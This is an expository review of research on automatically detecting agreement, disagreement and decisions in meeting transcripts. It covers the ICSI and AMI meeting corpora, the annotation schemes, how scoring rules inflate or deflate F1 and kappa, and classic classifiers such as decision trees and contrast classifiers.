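# Automatic detection of decisions and agreement in meeting transcripts and threads

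## What is detected and how success is measured

A program that detects decisions and agreement marks the places in a meeting transcript or written thread where people agree, disagree, or decide something. The usual purpose is to help people find these places later. *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech* (Hsueh and Moore, 2007) gives the example of an engineer who is new to a project and wants to review the major decisions from past meetings. Playback and keyword search alone work badly for this. *Agreement Detection in Multiparty Conversation* (Germesin and Wilson, 2009) mentions audits of past decisions as another use.

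Much of the difficulty comes from short words such as "yeah." Suppose three colleagues are planning a training day. Maya says, "I rang the hotel about the room," and Tom says "Yeah" before she continues, "They want a deposit by Friday." "That's short notice," says Priya. "Yeah, it really is," Tom answers. Maya proposes, "Let's pay it and take the fourteenth." "Yeah, let's do that," says Priya, and Tom adds, "I'll ring them back this afternoon."

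Tom's first "yeah" is a backchannel, a short response that shows he is listening but need not endorse anything. *Turn-taking Labeling Guidelines*, by Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues, describes a backchannel's message as "I hear you and please continue". This fits because Maya has not yet said anything that Tom could agree or disagree with. His second "yeah" is an agreement, an utterance or message in which one person endorses what another has said or proposed. He is endorsing Priya's remark about the notice, which does not commit him to anything about the booking. Priya's "yeah" is also an agreement, but she is endorsing a proposal. Together with Maya's proposal and Tom's offer to ring the hotel, it is good evidence that the three have made a decision. A group makes a decision when it adopts a course of action or an answer to a question before it.

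Whether they have reached closure is a separate matter. A group reaches closure when it settles a question by its own formal or customary procedure, so that the question stays settled unless someone reopens it. This team's custom may be that Lena, who holds the budget and is on holiday, approves every deposit. In that case the date is still open, but a reader could not tell that from the eight turns.

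Accepting an offer is evidence of having understood it, since nobody can accept an offer they haven't understood. *ISO 24617-2 Annotation Guidelines* (DialogBank, 2015) illustrates this with an offer of coffee. The reverse does not hold. *Draft of DAMSL* (Allen and Core, 1997), a manual for labelling dialogue, gives an example in which "okay" at least acknowledges the previous utterance and may also accept it. "Yeah" is commonly used as a backchannel, a sign that someone is listening. In the American telephone conversations of the Switchboard collection, it made up 34% of plain backchannels, second only to "uh-huh", according to *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997). A program that treated every "yeah" as assent would therefore mislabel many signs of listening as agreement.

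The questions are how well software can detect backchannels, agreements, decisions and closure, and what detecting one of them proves about the others.

### The ICSI and AMI meetings

Most of the evidence on speech comes from two collections of recorded meetings, and they differ in ways that affect both questions.

The older collection, described in *ICSI Meeting Transcripts* (Janin, Edwards and colleagues, 2004), covers 75 meetings held at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley between 2000 and 2002. It contains about 72 hours of speech and 795,000 words from 53 speakers. Each meeting had between three and ten participants, six on average. Most ran just under an hour, with a range of 17 to 103 minutes. These were mainly regular weekly meetings that would have happened anyway, but they are an unusual sample of working life. *The ICSI Meeting Recorder Dialog Act (MRDA) Corpus*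 (Shriberg, Dhillon and colleagues) reports that 29 of the 75 were meetings of the project that was making the recordings, and another 23 were meetings of a group that worked on speech recognition. The participants wore microphones and knew exactly what the recordings were for.

The AMI collection is named after Augmented Multi-party Interaction, a European research project. *The AMI Meeting Corpus* (Carletta, Ashby and colleagues, 2005) describes 100 hours of recordings, mostly of role-played meetings but some of natural ones. According to AMI's *Implementation and Evaluation Results* (2006), the main role-played part has 35 series, usually of four meetings each, and lasts roughly 72 hours in all. The research on decisions uses this part. Hsueh and Moore worked with 50 of its meetings, each about half an hour long.

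In the role-play, four people act as the project manager, marketing expert, user interface designer and industrial designer at an electronics company that wants a new television remote control. None has professional design training. Each gets a short briefing and e-mailed hints from a simulated coach. The four meetings follow the phases of a design project (kick-off, functional design, conceptual design, detailed design) and the whole project takes one day. Participants also receive e-mails from invented colleagues, such as a head of department. These e-mails are meant to influence the work and are the same for every group.

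Carletta and colleagues used an artificial setting to hold fixed the factors that shape a group's behaviour, which makes effects easier to see. These factors include the group's task, its members' roles and skills, the organisation's culture and outside pressure, and an observer of natural meetings seldom knows enough about them to tell what caused what. Carletta and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently on an artificial task than in their daily lives. Based on earlier role-plays, including some with crisis management teams, they expected their results to carry over to real groups, and they planned to use the natural meetings as a check. Shriberg and colleagues argue instead that meetings with real topics, debates and social dynamics should generalise more readily to other real meetings.

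Politeness is the most obvious concern in detecting agreement. The AMI participants had never met before the recording, and Germesin and Wilson suspect that this made them hesitant to contradict one another. In the 20 meetings they used, annotators had marked 636 agreements and only 70 disagreements, about nine to one. In ICSI data that they review, earlier researchers had classed 9% of the stretches of talk as positive and 6% as negative, a ratio of three to two. Part of this difference comes from labelling rather than politeness between strangers, because the earlier researchers labelled single-word positive responses as backchannels, which removed many agreements from the count.

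The fixed agenda matters more for detecting decisions, because the script calls for them at predictable points. Hsueh and Moore found decision-related talk in 80% of the topic segments labelled "costing" and 58% of those labelled "budget", but in only 7% of those about existing products and none of those about trend-watching. A program trained on such meetings can do fairly well by learning where decisions tend to fall in a remote-control project, but that knowledge is little help in detecting decisions in a hospital committee's meetings.

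The role-play also makes decision and closure harder to tell apart, because the project ends the same day, nobody has to manufacture the remote control, and there are at most a few hours in which a choice could be reversed. AMI is therefore reasonable for studying how people voice a decision, but of little use for studying whether decisions last.

### The units that receive labels

Detectors usually attach their labels to dialogue acts, which are stretches of one speaker's talk classified by what they do, such as informing, suggesting or assessing. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated speaking as a way of acting. AMI's scheme has 15 types. In a count of 102,198 acts from the role-played meetings, informing accounts for 28.3%, assessments for 18.6%, backchannels for 11.0% and suggestions for 7.9%. None of the types is "agree" or "decide". In Germesin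 and Wilson's training data, about two-thirds of the agreements were labelled as assessments and 13% as backchannels, which suggests that agreements and backchannels are hard to tell apart even for people who have the recording. Researchers who want agreements or decisions from AMI must therefore add another layer of labels.

The scheme that Shriberg and colleagues applied to the ICSI meetings is more detailed, with 11 general tags and 39 specific ones. It includes a tag for acceptance, but that tag also covers "yes" as the answer to a question, so confirming that the printer is working and consenting to a budget can get the same label.

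Some work instead uses the spurt, a stretch of one speaker's talk with no pause longer than half a second. Software can find spurts almost entirely from timing, whereas identifying dialogue acts takes judgement. But spurts correspond poorly to what people are doing when they talk. In Germesin and Wilson's figures for hand-made transcripts, a spurt averages 11.1 words, a hand-marked dialogue act 6.2, and an agreement only 2.9. If Priya had gone straight from "Yeah, let's do that" to a question about lunch, a single spurt would have contained both an acceptance and a change of subject, and the two would have had to share one label.

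An adjacency pair links two utterances by different speakers, the first of which calls for the second, such as a question and its answer or a proposal and its acceptance. Pairs matter here because "yeah" answers something different each of the three times it appears in the invented exchange. They are only a partial guide, because people often agree with remarks that did not ask for a response. Germesin and Wilson compared the agreements and disagreements in AMI, each linked to the remark it was aimed at, with the pairs that annotators had marked separately, and 62.7% matched.

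### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with labels that people have made by hand. Let TP be the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of true items that the detector missed, and TN the number of other items that it rightly left alone. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true items that the detector flags
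- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

In an invented transcript of 1,000 utterances, 20 belong to decisions. A detector flags 40 utterances and is right about 12, so it raises 28 false alarms, misses 8 true items and correctly ignores 952. Its precision is 12/40, or 30%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, which prevents a program from scoring well by flagging everything. A program that flagged all 1,000 utterances would have perfect recall and 2% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 0.51 but an F1 of 0.04.

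Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is a badly misleading measure here, though most people would choose it first. The detector above classifies 964 of 1,000 utterances correctly (96.4%), but a useless detector that flags nothing scores higher, with 980 correct (98%).

Accuracy can be misleading for this task. Agreements and decisions have a low base rate (the share of all items that truly belong to the class being sought), so a system that always answers "no" is nearly always right. On Germesin and Wilson's test data, a baseline that put every segment in the most common class reached 97.8% accuracy without finding any agreements, and their best system reached only 98.1%.

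Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give:

- kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of items on which the two labellers give the same label. Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Researchers mostly use it to compare human annotators with one another; Shriberg and colleagues report 0.80 for dialogue acts in six broad classes. It works equally well for comparing a detector with human labels. In the example, Po is 0.964. The human labels mark 2% of utterances and the detector marks 4%, so Pe is 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.9416, and kappa is about 0.38. For the detector that flags nothing, Po and Pe are both 0.98, so kappa is zero.

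### Scoring rules and why they matter

All of this depends on knowing what counts as a correct flag, which is far from obvious for decisions. In the invented exchange, the decision could be at Maya's proposal, Priya's "yeah" or Tom's offer to ring, and two careful annotators could easily choose differently. Hsueh and Moore therefore use a lenient match, which accepts a detection up to 20 seconds before or after the true item. This is sensible for someone who wants to jump to the right place in a recording, because a flag ten seconds early does no harm.

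The lenient rule also makes it easier for a flag to be right by chance. An AMI meeting has around 800 dialogue acts in half an hour, so a 40-second window spans about 18 of them. Hsueh and Moore's annotators marked 554 of some 37,400 acts as decision-related, or about 1.5% (11 per meeting). A random flag would therefore be right 1.5% of the time under exact matching. With the lenient rule, 11 windows of 40 seconds could cover up to about a quarter of the meeting, and a random flag would be right that often. The true figure will be lower because decision-related acts cluster and their windows overlap, but it will still be many times higher than under exact matching.

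Using a larger unit has a similar effect. Hsueh and Moore also tested whether their detector could identify topic segments that contained a decision. Of 623 segments, 198 did, so the base rate rises to 32%, and a program that flagged every segment would get an F1 of 0.48. With all its features, their detector had a precision of 35% on dialogue acts and 56% on segments, although both figures came from the same underlying output.

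Researchers can also change the pool of items before detection starts. Hsueh and Moore's earlier system looked only at acts that people had already picked out for a summary of the meeting. In that pool about one act in eight was decision-related. Suppose the invented detector kept its recall of 60% and went on raising false alarms on the same share of irrelevant items, about 2.9%. At a base rate of 12.7%, its precision would jump from 30% to 75%. (This flatters it somewhat, since acts that merit a place in a summary are probably harder to tell apart from decisions than ordinary chatter is.)

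The table compares these cases. For the lenient row, suppose that 10 of the 28 false alarms are within 20 seconds of a true item and 4 of the 8 missed items are within 20 seconds of a flag.

| Invented detector and scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything, exact match | 2% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Flags 40 of 1,000, exact match | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
| The same 40 flags, lenient match | 55% | 80% | 0.65 |
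| Same recall and false-alarm rate, 12.7% base rate, exact match | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |

The detector's ability is the same in the last three rows, and its F1 changes only because the scoring rule does. If the three F1 values appeared in separate papers, ranking the systems by them would rank only the scoring rules.

Strict rules, by contrast, understate agreement. Shriberg and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed on the boundaries between dialogue acts, counting a word as matched only if both annotators had placed it in exactly the same utterance. In their example, two annotators divide up the words "yeah, I agree, it's a hard decision". Both treat "yeah" as a separate utterance, but one splits the rest into two utterances and the other keeps it as one. They disagree about a single boundary, but "yeah" is the only one of the seven words that matches, so the score is 0.14.

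None of these measures reflects how serious a mistake is, which, as the AMI researchers point out, depends on how people use the output. Someone who uses the 40 flags as bookmarks in a recording can skip the 28 wrong ones in a few minutes, but if they file the flags as the record of the meeting, that record has 28 entries that are not decisions and is missing 8 utterances that were part of a decision.

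## Labelling agreements and decisions by hand

Researchers usually build a detector by training a program on thousands of utterances that people have labelled. The program learns what tends to go with each label, so it flags the kinds of utterance the annotators marked. If they marked proposals and ignored assent, it will flag proposals, though its makers may still call it a decision detector. Two programs trained on different kinds of labels can each do well on their own labels but rarely flag the same utterance.

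### Working backwards from a summary

Someone reading a transcript from the top cannot tell whether "we could make it out of rubber" belongs to a decision, because that depends on whether the group later chooses rubber. For this reason Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *What Decisions Have You Made*, used labels that annotators had made by working backwards from the outcome:

1. Annotators browse the record of an AMI meeting and write a summary in their own words, addressed to the project manager, of the decisions in it.
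2. Three other annotators make extractive summaries, which consist of dialogue acts copied from the transcript. They select about 10% of the acts, enough for a manager who missed the meeting to understand what happened.
3. These three go through the extracted acts one by one. If an act supports a sentence in the written decision summary, they link the two.
4. Any act with at least one link counts as a decision-related dialogue act.

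The annotators found about four decisions per meeting and made around two links to each sentence about a decision. These links produced the 554 decision-related acts in the 50 meetings. An earlier check of the procedure gave kappa values between 0.5 and 0.8. Computational linguists often treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels and 0.67 as the lowest tolerable value, so agreement ranged from poor to good.

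The procedure favours utterances that state what the group chose over utterances that accept it. An act can count as decision-related only if an annotator first thought it worth extracting, and a bare "yeah" would be of no use to an absent manager. If the writer of the decision summary overlooks a decision, the talk that produced it is not labelled, however carefully the other annotators work. Hsueh and Moore give no separate figure for how often two summary writers would list the same decisions.

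They also settled disagreements between annotators by picking one annotator at random for each meeting and treating that person's labels as correct.

### Labelling by role in the decision

Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, label what each utterance contributes to a decision. Existing tags for dialogue acts, such as AMI's "suggest", were too general for them, since a suggestion that the group ignores gets the same tag as one that it adopts. They use four classes of decision dialogue act:

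- issue: an utterance that raises the question
- resolution proposal: an utterance that proposes the answer the group goes on to adopt
- resolution restatement: an utterance that confirms that answer or sums it up
- agreement: an utterance that explicitly signals agreement with it

An utterance can belong to more than one class. Proposals that the group rejects belong to none, so these annotators need hindsight too.

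Their main example, slightly edited from an AMI meeting, is about how to power the remote control. A asks whether there will be a backup, and B asks whether they really need one. Both utterances are labelled as issues. A then suggests relying on kinetic energy alone, as the bold and innovative choice, and this is the resolution proposal. C says "yeah", and so does B after a false start. Both responses are agreements. A adds that it could even be a selling point, and C laughs and says "yeah". D mentions the environmental appeal, and A says "yeah". B's summary, "Okay, fully kinetic energy", is both a restatement and an agreement, and D's "Good" is another agreement.

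The remarks about selling points and the environment fit none of the four classes, so the "yeah" after each is hard to label. Fernández and colleagues list "yeah" among the agreements in this exchange without separating the four instances. C's laughing "yeah" might endorse the plan or only the remark about selling points. A's "yeah" probably endorses what D has just said, since the plan was A's own idea.

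Fernández and colleagues labelled 17 AMI meetings in this way, a total of 15,680 utterances. About 40 utterances per meeting, or 4.3%, received at least one label, and almost half of these were agreements. Every decision they marked included an issue, a proposal and an agreement, although their rules did not require all three. This is weaker evidence that groups voice assent when they decide than it appears, because the labellers were two of the researchers who had built the scheme around this sequence. They might not have recognised a decision if a project manager had announced a choice and nobody had answered.

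The reliability figures have a similar weakness. One author labelled nine meetings and the other ten, with only two in common. Kappa on those two meetings ranged from 0.63 for agreement to 0.73 for resolution proposal. Outsiders would probably do worse, because people who helped to design a scheme should find it easier to apply consistently.

### The same meetings under both schemes

Hsueh and Moore's labels also covered these 17 meetings, so Fernández and colleagues could compare the two schemes utterance by utterance. The labels mostly fell on different utterances, although the totals were similar, at about 40 labelled utterances per meeting under the role scheme and 30 under the summary scheme. The summary scheme's total is higher than the 11 or so per meeting used in Hsueh and Moore's own experiments, perhaps because the comparison pooled the labels of several annotators.

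| Label in the role scheme | Share of all utterances | Share also decision-related in the summary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | under 0.9% | about 7% |
| Resolution (proposal or restatement) | about 1.4% | about 32% |
| Agreement | just over 2% | about 1.5% |
| Any of these | 4.3% | 12.22% |

A program that reproduced the role labels perfectly would have a precision of 12%, a recall of about 16% and an F1 of 0.14 when scored by exact matching against the summary labels. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the program did not work.

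Fernández and colleagues report negative kappa values for the comparison, which would mean that the schemes agree less than expected by chance. But their averages imply a kappa of about 0.1 if every utterance in the meetings is included, so they may have left out the utterances that neither scheme labelled. The two sets of labels overlap little on either calculation.

The differences between the two sets of labels may have two causes, with very different consequences for a user. One is that the schemes define their targets differently, which explains the agreement row well. The 17 meetings contain roughly 320 agreement utterances, and only about five of them were labelled decision-related under the summary scheme, compared with about 3% of all utterances. An utterance that accepted a decision was therefore less likely to get that label than an utterance picked at random. Both teams could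 have had the same decision in mind and marked different parts of it, in which case the difference wouldn't matter to someone who wants to jump to the right minute of a recording.

The other cause is that the two teams sometimes disagreed about where the group was making a decision. The resolution row is the best place to check this, because a resolution states what the group chose, and a meeting summary ought to include it. Yet about two-thirds of the resolution utterances have no counterpart. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless, since an annotator may have extracted a different utterance with the same content, such as a recap near the end. The rest would be decisions that only one team saw, and a user could then miss a decision or read about one that the group never made. Fernández and colleagues do not say how much of the mismatch each cause explains. Matching the two sets by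 decision instead of by utterance would have answered much of that question.

### Labelling agreement and disagreement

Annotators need less hindsight to mark agreement than to mark decisions, because they only have to judge how one person responds to another. Their main problem is deciding whether "yeah" expresses agreement or only shows that the person is listening.

Hillard, Ostendorf and Shriberg (2003), in *Detection Of Agreement vs. Disagreement In Meetings*, labelled spurts from the ICSI meetings as positive, negative, backchannel or other. The annotators read the transcript while listening to the recording, according to Alexandropoulou (2014), in *Detection of Agreement and Disagreement*, a thesis that uses the same labels. They labelled the first 450 spurts of each of four meetings, 1,800 in all. All four were weekly meetings of the project that was making the recordings, and the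 labels stop before the end of each meeting, when a group might be expected to sum up. Hahn, Ladner and Ostendorf (2006) report in *Agreement/Disagreement Classification* that 23% of the spurts were backchannels and 62% were other. That leaves only around 160 agreements and 110 disagreements, very little data for training a program.

The scheme's most important rule counts single-word positive spurts as backchannels. Germesin and Wilson quote the two reasons for it: such spurts are trivial to detect, and they may encourage the speaker to continue more than they express agreement. The second reason fits Tom's first "yeah", which he says while Maya is still explaining about the hotel, but it fits the kinetic-energy exchange badly. There, D says "Good" just after B has summed up the plan, yet the ICSI rule would make it a backchannel if it stood alone as a spurt. Fernández and colleagues label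 the same word as agreement with a decision, while an annotator extracting material for an absent manager would most likely skip it.

Following earlier work, Hahn and colleagues merged the positive and backchannel classes back together before calculating accuracy. The resulting accuracy shows whether a program can separate disagreement from the merged class, but not whether it can tell agreement from a signal that someone is listening.

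Alexandropoulou gives examples of "yeah" under three labels. "Uh but yeah" counts as disagreement. "Yeah ageist yeah yeah" counts as agreement, in an exchange where the speaker joins in teasing a colleague who would rather not recruit anyone under 21 for the recordings. In the third example, one researcher is describing the kind of overlapping speech that offers friendly encouragement, and another's "yeah" counts as a backchannel. The listener may well have agreed with the description, but under the rule for single words the "yeah" would be labelled a backchannel either way.

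In *Automatically Identifying Agreement and Disagreement in Speech*, a slide presentation that reviews this research, Koncel-Kedziorski, Kahn and Jaja give the ICSI annotators' kappa as 0.6. They describe it as not high and criticise Hillard and colleagues for hardly discussing it. They also object to the classes themselves, arguing that agreement comes in degrees.

The scheme in Wilson's (2008) *Annotating Subjective Content in Meetings* deals with some of these problems. Wilson adapted it for AMI from a method of marking opinions in news articles. Germesin and Wilson explain that an early version grouped agreement with other positive attitudes, and that Wilson later put agreement and disagreement in separate classes of their own. This change distinguishes liking a design from agreeing with a colleague about it. To count as an agreement, an utterance must express a "private state", an attitude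 that other people can only infer. Grudging concessions qualify, so they get the same label as enthusiastic agreement. That is reasonable for finding out whether the group went ahead with a plan, but misleading for judging how much support the plan had.

Wilson's annotators also record what the agreement is about, whether the speaker agrees personally or on behalf of the group, and which words the speaker is agreeing with. These target words are especially useful for finding decisions. In Germesin and Wilson's training data, only 20% of the targets of agreements and disagreements were suggestions, while 33% were statements of information and 25% were assessments. People were mostly responding to claims and opinions, as Tom does when he agrees that Friday is short notice. Even a detector that found every agreement would mostly find places where nobody was accepting a proposal.

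It is also useful to note whom a speaker agrees for. When someone says "we're all happy with that", the annotator records a claim about the group, which the other members may not share.

This extra detail makes reliability harder to measure. Kappa assumes that both annotators have labelled the same list of items, but Wilson's annotators mark words, phrases or whole statements as they see fit. *Annotating Multiparty Discourse* (Wacholder, Muresan and colleagues, 2014) identifies such fuzzy boundaries as one of the main difficulties in annotating complex conversation. For their detector, Germesin and Wilson avoided the problem by labelling dialogue acts as agreements if they overlapped with a marked passage. As usual, the larger unit raises the base rate. Agreements contain 1.6% of the words in the 20 meetings, but 3.6% of the dialogue acts in the training set carry the label.

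### What annotator reliability implies for a detector's score

If two careful people disagree about which utterances belong to a decision, a program cannot match both of them. Their kappa gives a rough idea of the best score to hope for. Suppose that each annotator marks the same share *p* of all utterances, and score one of them as if she were a detector, with the other's labels as the truth. Her F1 is then:

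- F1 = 1 − (1 − kappa)(1 − *p*)

When the label is rare, *p* is close to zero and F1 is almost equal to kappa. At Hsueh and Moore's base rate of 1.5%, a kappa of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.8 gives 0.80. This assumes that their kappa covers all the acts in a meeting, not only the extracted ones. For the agreement class in the role scheme, a kappa of 0.63 gives an F1 of 0.64. An F1 of 0.6 under exact matching is therefore about what a second annotator would get on these labels.

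A detector could legitimately agree with each annotator somewhat more than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose there is a correct answer about which utterances belong to decisions, and the two annotators make equally many mistakes, independently of each other. A perfect detector's kappa with either annotator would then be the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other, which is 0.71 where they reach 0.5 and 0.89 where they reach 0.8. A program that scored well above this would probably have picked up the annotators' habits, which are of no use to someone looking for decisions. Hsueh and Moore's random choice of annotator gives some protection against this, because the program has no way to predict whose labels will be used for the next meeting.

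The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is optimistic, however. Annotators who link acts to the same written summary will all miss the decisions that its writer left out, and these shared omissions will not lower their kappa. Good reliability within each team also cannot show which scheme is right when the two teams disagree about where a decision is.

Annotators assigned all of these labels afterwards by studying the transcript or recording, without asking the participants whether they considered the matter settled. In the exchange about the training day, Priya could have told an annotator that the deposit still needed Lena's approval.

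## Detecting agreement and disagreement in meeting speech

A detector of spoken agreement splits a recording or its transcript into units, computes features of each unit, and uses them to sort the units into classes such as agreement, disagreement and other. Some systems then identify whom the speaker is agreeing with. The classic systems for meetings date from 2003 to 2009, before large language models, and their scores reflect what researchers could do with hand-picked features and a few hours of labelled talk.

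In one AMI meeting, the industrial designer complains that remote controls are a pain to find, and the user interface designer says "Hm." The industrial designer adds that the remote has always been kicked under the table when you want it, and the project manager replies, "Yeah, that's right." A program should treat the project manager's reply as one unit, classify it as an agreement, and link it to the industrial designer.

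### From speech to features

Spurts often break off in the middle of a thought, so Hillard and colleagues had people adjust the boundaries. Germesin and Wilson preferred dialogue acts. A program that marked these on hand-made transcripts produced units averaging 11.0 words, almost as long as spurts and nearly twice as long as the acts that people had marked. Germesin and Wilson therefore used the hand-marked acts, which a working product would not have.

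The most useful features come from the words. They include the number of words in the unit, its first and last words, and whether it contains certain keywords. Hillard and colleagues chose keywords by an "effectiveness ratio", which Germesin and Wilson also used:

- effectiveness ratio = frequency of a phrase in one class / its frequency in all other classes combined

Germesin and Wilson report a ratio of 2.5 for "that's right", which is the ratio it would have if it occurred 10 times in agreements and 4 times elsewhere. With those counts, a program that treated every "that's right" as a sign of agreement would be correct 10 times out of 14, or 71%. In general, a ratio of *r* corresponds to a precision of *r* / (1 + *r*), if frequency means a simple count.

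No keywords signal disagreement this reliably. "No no" scores 0.43 and a single "no" scores 0.10, so "no" would correctly signal disagreement only about one time in eleven. Germesin and Wilson therefore dropped the disagreement keywords. *Identifying Agreement/Disagreement in Conversational Speech*, by Wang, Precoda and colleagues, includes an example that helps explain the low score for "no". One speaker says "This is not black and white, is it?" and the other agrees by replying "No, it isn't".

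The ratio also has the weakness of ranking reliable but rare phrases highly. The top phrase for agreement in the AMI data is "think so too", at 6.0, which could mean six occurrences in agreements and one elsewhere. In Germesin and Wilson's four test meetings, a rule matching phrases such as "I agree" and "I think so" applied to 4 of 3,920 units. It was right all four times but missed dozens of other agreements.

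Hillard and colleagues also built a small language model for each class, which estimates the probability of a word sequence from pairs of neighbouring words. If the model trained on agreements gives "yeah exactly" a much higher probability than the other models, that is evidence of agreement even if neither word is on the keyword list.

Prosodic features describe the pitch, loudness and duration of the words, and the pauses around them. Structural features describe the unit's place in the conversation, such as who spoke last and whether two people spoke at the same time. The number of words is also informative, since disagreements in the AMI data average 6.3 words, more than twice the average for agreements. The usual explanation is that people feel obliged to give reasons when they disagree.

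Alexandropoulou tested some less obvious features on the ICSI spurts. One set of features compared each spurt with the speaker's own habits, for example by dividing its length by that of the speaker's longest spurt in the meeting. Another measured whether speakers copied each other's use of function words such as articles and prepositions. They were more likely to do so in disagreeing spurts. Features based on words and parts of speech were already a very strong baseline, and the new features improved on it only somewhat.

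### Learning from four ICSI meetings

Only 9% of the ICSI spurts that Hillard and colleagues had labelled were positive and 6% negative, while 23% were backchannel and 62% other. A program trained on such data can do well by labelling most spurts "other". To prevent this, Hillard and colleagues repeated examples of the smaller classes until all four were equally common in the training data. They then trained a decision tree, which assigns a label by applying a series of tests to the features, such as whether the spurt contains an agreement keyword.

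They also used 8,094 unlabelled spurts. According to the slides by Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, the procedure first sorted these spurts into classes with simple rules and trained a language model on each class. It then moved each spurt to the class whose model best fitted its words, retrained the models, and repeated these steps until no spurt changed class. The resulting labels, errors included, served as training data for the decision tree.

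In their main result, the system recovered nearly 80% of the "agree/disagree" utterances, with a confusion rate of only 3%, even on transcripts made by a speech recogniser with a word error rate above 45%. (Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken.) Alexandropoulou notes that prosodic and word features did about equally well on these transcripts, so the system did not depend entirely on the recogniser's words. Combining the two brought no further gain.

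The 80% is impressive for such poor transcripts, but it may be a poor measure of how well the system detects agreement. *A Comparison of Discriminative EM-Based Semi-Supervised Learning algorithms on Agreement/Disagreement classification* (Hahn and Ostendorf, 2008) uses a similar measure on the same data and counts backchannels among the positive utterances to be recovered. If Hillard and colleagues did the same, backchannels made up 23 of every 38 positive utterances, or about 60%. A system could then reach nearly 80% while missing most of the real agreements.

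### Using what people said earlier

A decision tree of this kind labels each spurt largely on its own. Galley, McKeown and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying Agreement and Disagreement in Conversational Speech*, added the history of the conversation. Their system works in two stages:

1. For each spurt, it ranks earlier spurts by how likely they are to be the first half of an adjacency pair with this one. The evidence includes the words, the timing, and structural facts such as how many speakers came in between.
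2. It classifies the spurt as agreement, disagreement, backchannel or other, using the spurt's own features, the pair it belongs to, and earlier agreements and disagreements between the people involved.

The second stage uses a Bayesian network, a model that specifies which variables affect the probability of which others. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues list these influences on whether speaker B agrees with speaker A: the statement just before, whether B recently agreed or disagreed with A, whether A recently agreed or disagreed with B, and agreement or disagreement involving third parties. For example, if Tom has just sided with Priya, and Priya disagrees with Maya, Tom is more likely to disagree with Maya too.

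How a speaker last responded to a colleague can change the label a program gives to the same words. As an invented example, suppose agreements normally outnumber disagreements by three to one, but the two are equally common when the speaker disagreed with the same colleague last time. The speaker now says "well, maybe", which is twice as likely in a disagreement as in an agreement. Normally the odds are then three to two in favour of agreement, a probability of 60%. After an earlier disagreement, the odds of agreement are one to two, or 33%, so the label changes to disagreement. In a new meeting, however, the earlier labels are the program's own guesses, so one mistake can lead to others.

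The full system reached an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.0% for a version that used only words. Some of the gain came from other additions, such as the duration of spurts, and Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues credit the conversational history with only about one percentage point. The test data was a single meeting with about 450 labelled spurts, so one point is four or five spurts. A gain that small could easily come from the choice of meeting. It is plausible that conversational history helps, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

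### When the class of interest is rare

Researchers have far more unlabelled meeting speech than labelled speech, and they can use the unlabelled speech through self-training. The program labels new spurts, adds the labels it is most confident about to its training data, and trains again. Hahn and colleagues found that this worsens the problem of rare classes. A program that seldom predicts disagreement adds hardly any new examples of it, so it predicts disagreement even less often in the next round.

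Their alternative is the contrast classifier. For each class, they train a classifier to tell labelled examples of that class from a sample of unlabelled speech of the same size. Its output for a spurt *x*, written cc(*x*), is the estimated probability that *x* came from the unlabelled speech. The ratio (1 − cc) / cc then estimates how much more typical *x* is of the class than of speech in general. Multiplying this by the class's share of the labelled data gives a score for each class, and the program picks the highest:

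- score = class share × (1 − cc) / cc

Suppose the disagreement classifier gives a spurt 0.1 and the "other" classifier gives it 0.6. The score for disagreement is 0.06 × 0.9/0.1, or 0.54, and the score for "other" is 0.62 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.41. Disagreement scores higher, although it is about ten times rarer, because the spurt looks nine times more typical of disagreements than of ordinary speech. Each classifier trains on equal numbers of examples from its two sources, so the size of the "other" class cannot bias it.

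Hahn and colleagues compared this method with three others, using 1,318 labelled spurts and 62,944 unlabelled ones. In the table, the support vector machine is a standard classifier trained only on the labelled spurts. In co-training, two different classifiers supply labels to each other.

| Training method | Accuracy | Recall for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.4% | 21.1% |
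| Self-training | 80.4% | 5.2% |
| Co-training | 85.1% | 47.4% |
| Contrast classifier | 83.0% | 68.5% |

The method with the highest accuracy missed almost four-fifths of the disagreements. The contrast classifier was 2.4 points less accurate but found more than three times as many disagreements, so it would suit someone looking for disputes in a recording better. The percentages fit almost exactly with a test meeting that contained 19 disagreements, of which the methods found 4, 1, 9 and 13. With so few disagreements, the exact values would change with another meeting, though the ranking is probably right.

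Hahn and Ostendorf later raised the accuracy on the smaller ICSI task to 89.8%, the best published at the time. In their method, co-EM, two classifiers alternately estimate how likely each unlabelled spurt is to belong to each class. Almost all of the improvement came from the choice of classifier, since a small neural network trained only on the labelled spurts already reached 89.4%. The remaining 0.4 points amount to about two of the 451 test utterances. Using ten times as much unlabelled speech did not raise the accuracy further.

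Wang, Yaman and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of agreement and disagreement in broadcast conversations*, had more labelled examples, drawn from English talk shows, interviews and call-in programmes. Their group's related study of English and Arabic reports the same English scores and gives more detail. Among 27,071 English utterances, annotators marked 673 agreeing responses (2.5%) and 278 disagreeing ones (1.0%).

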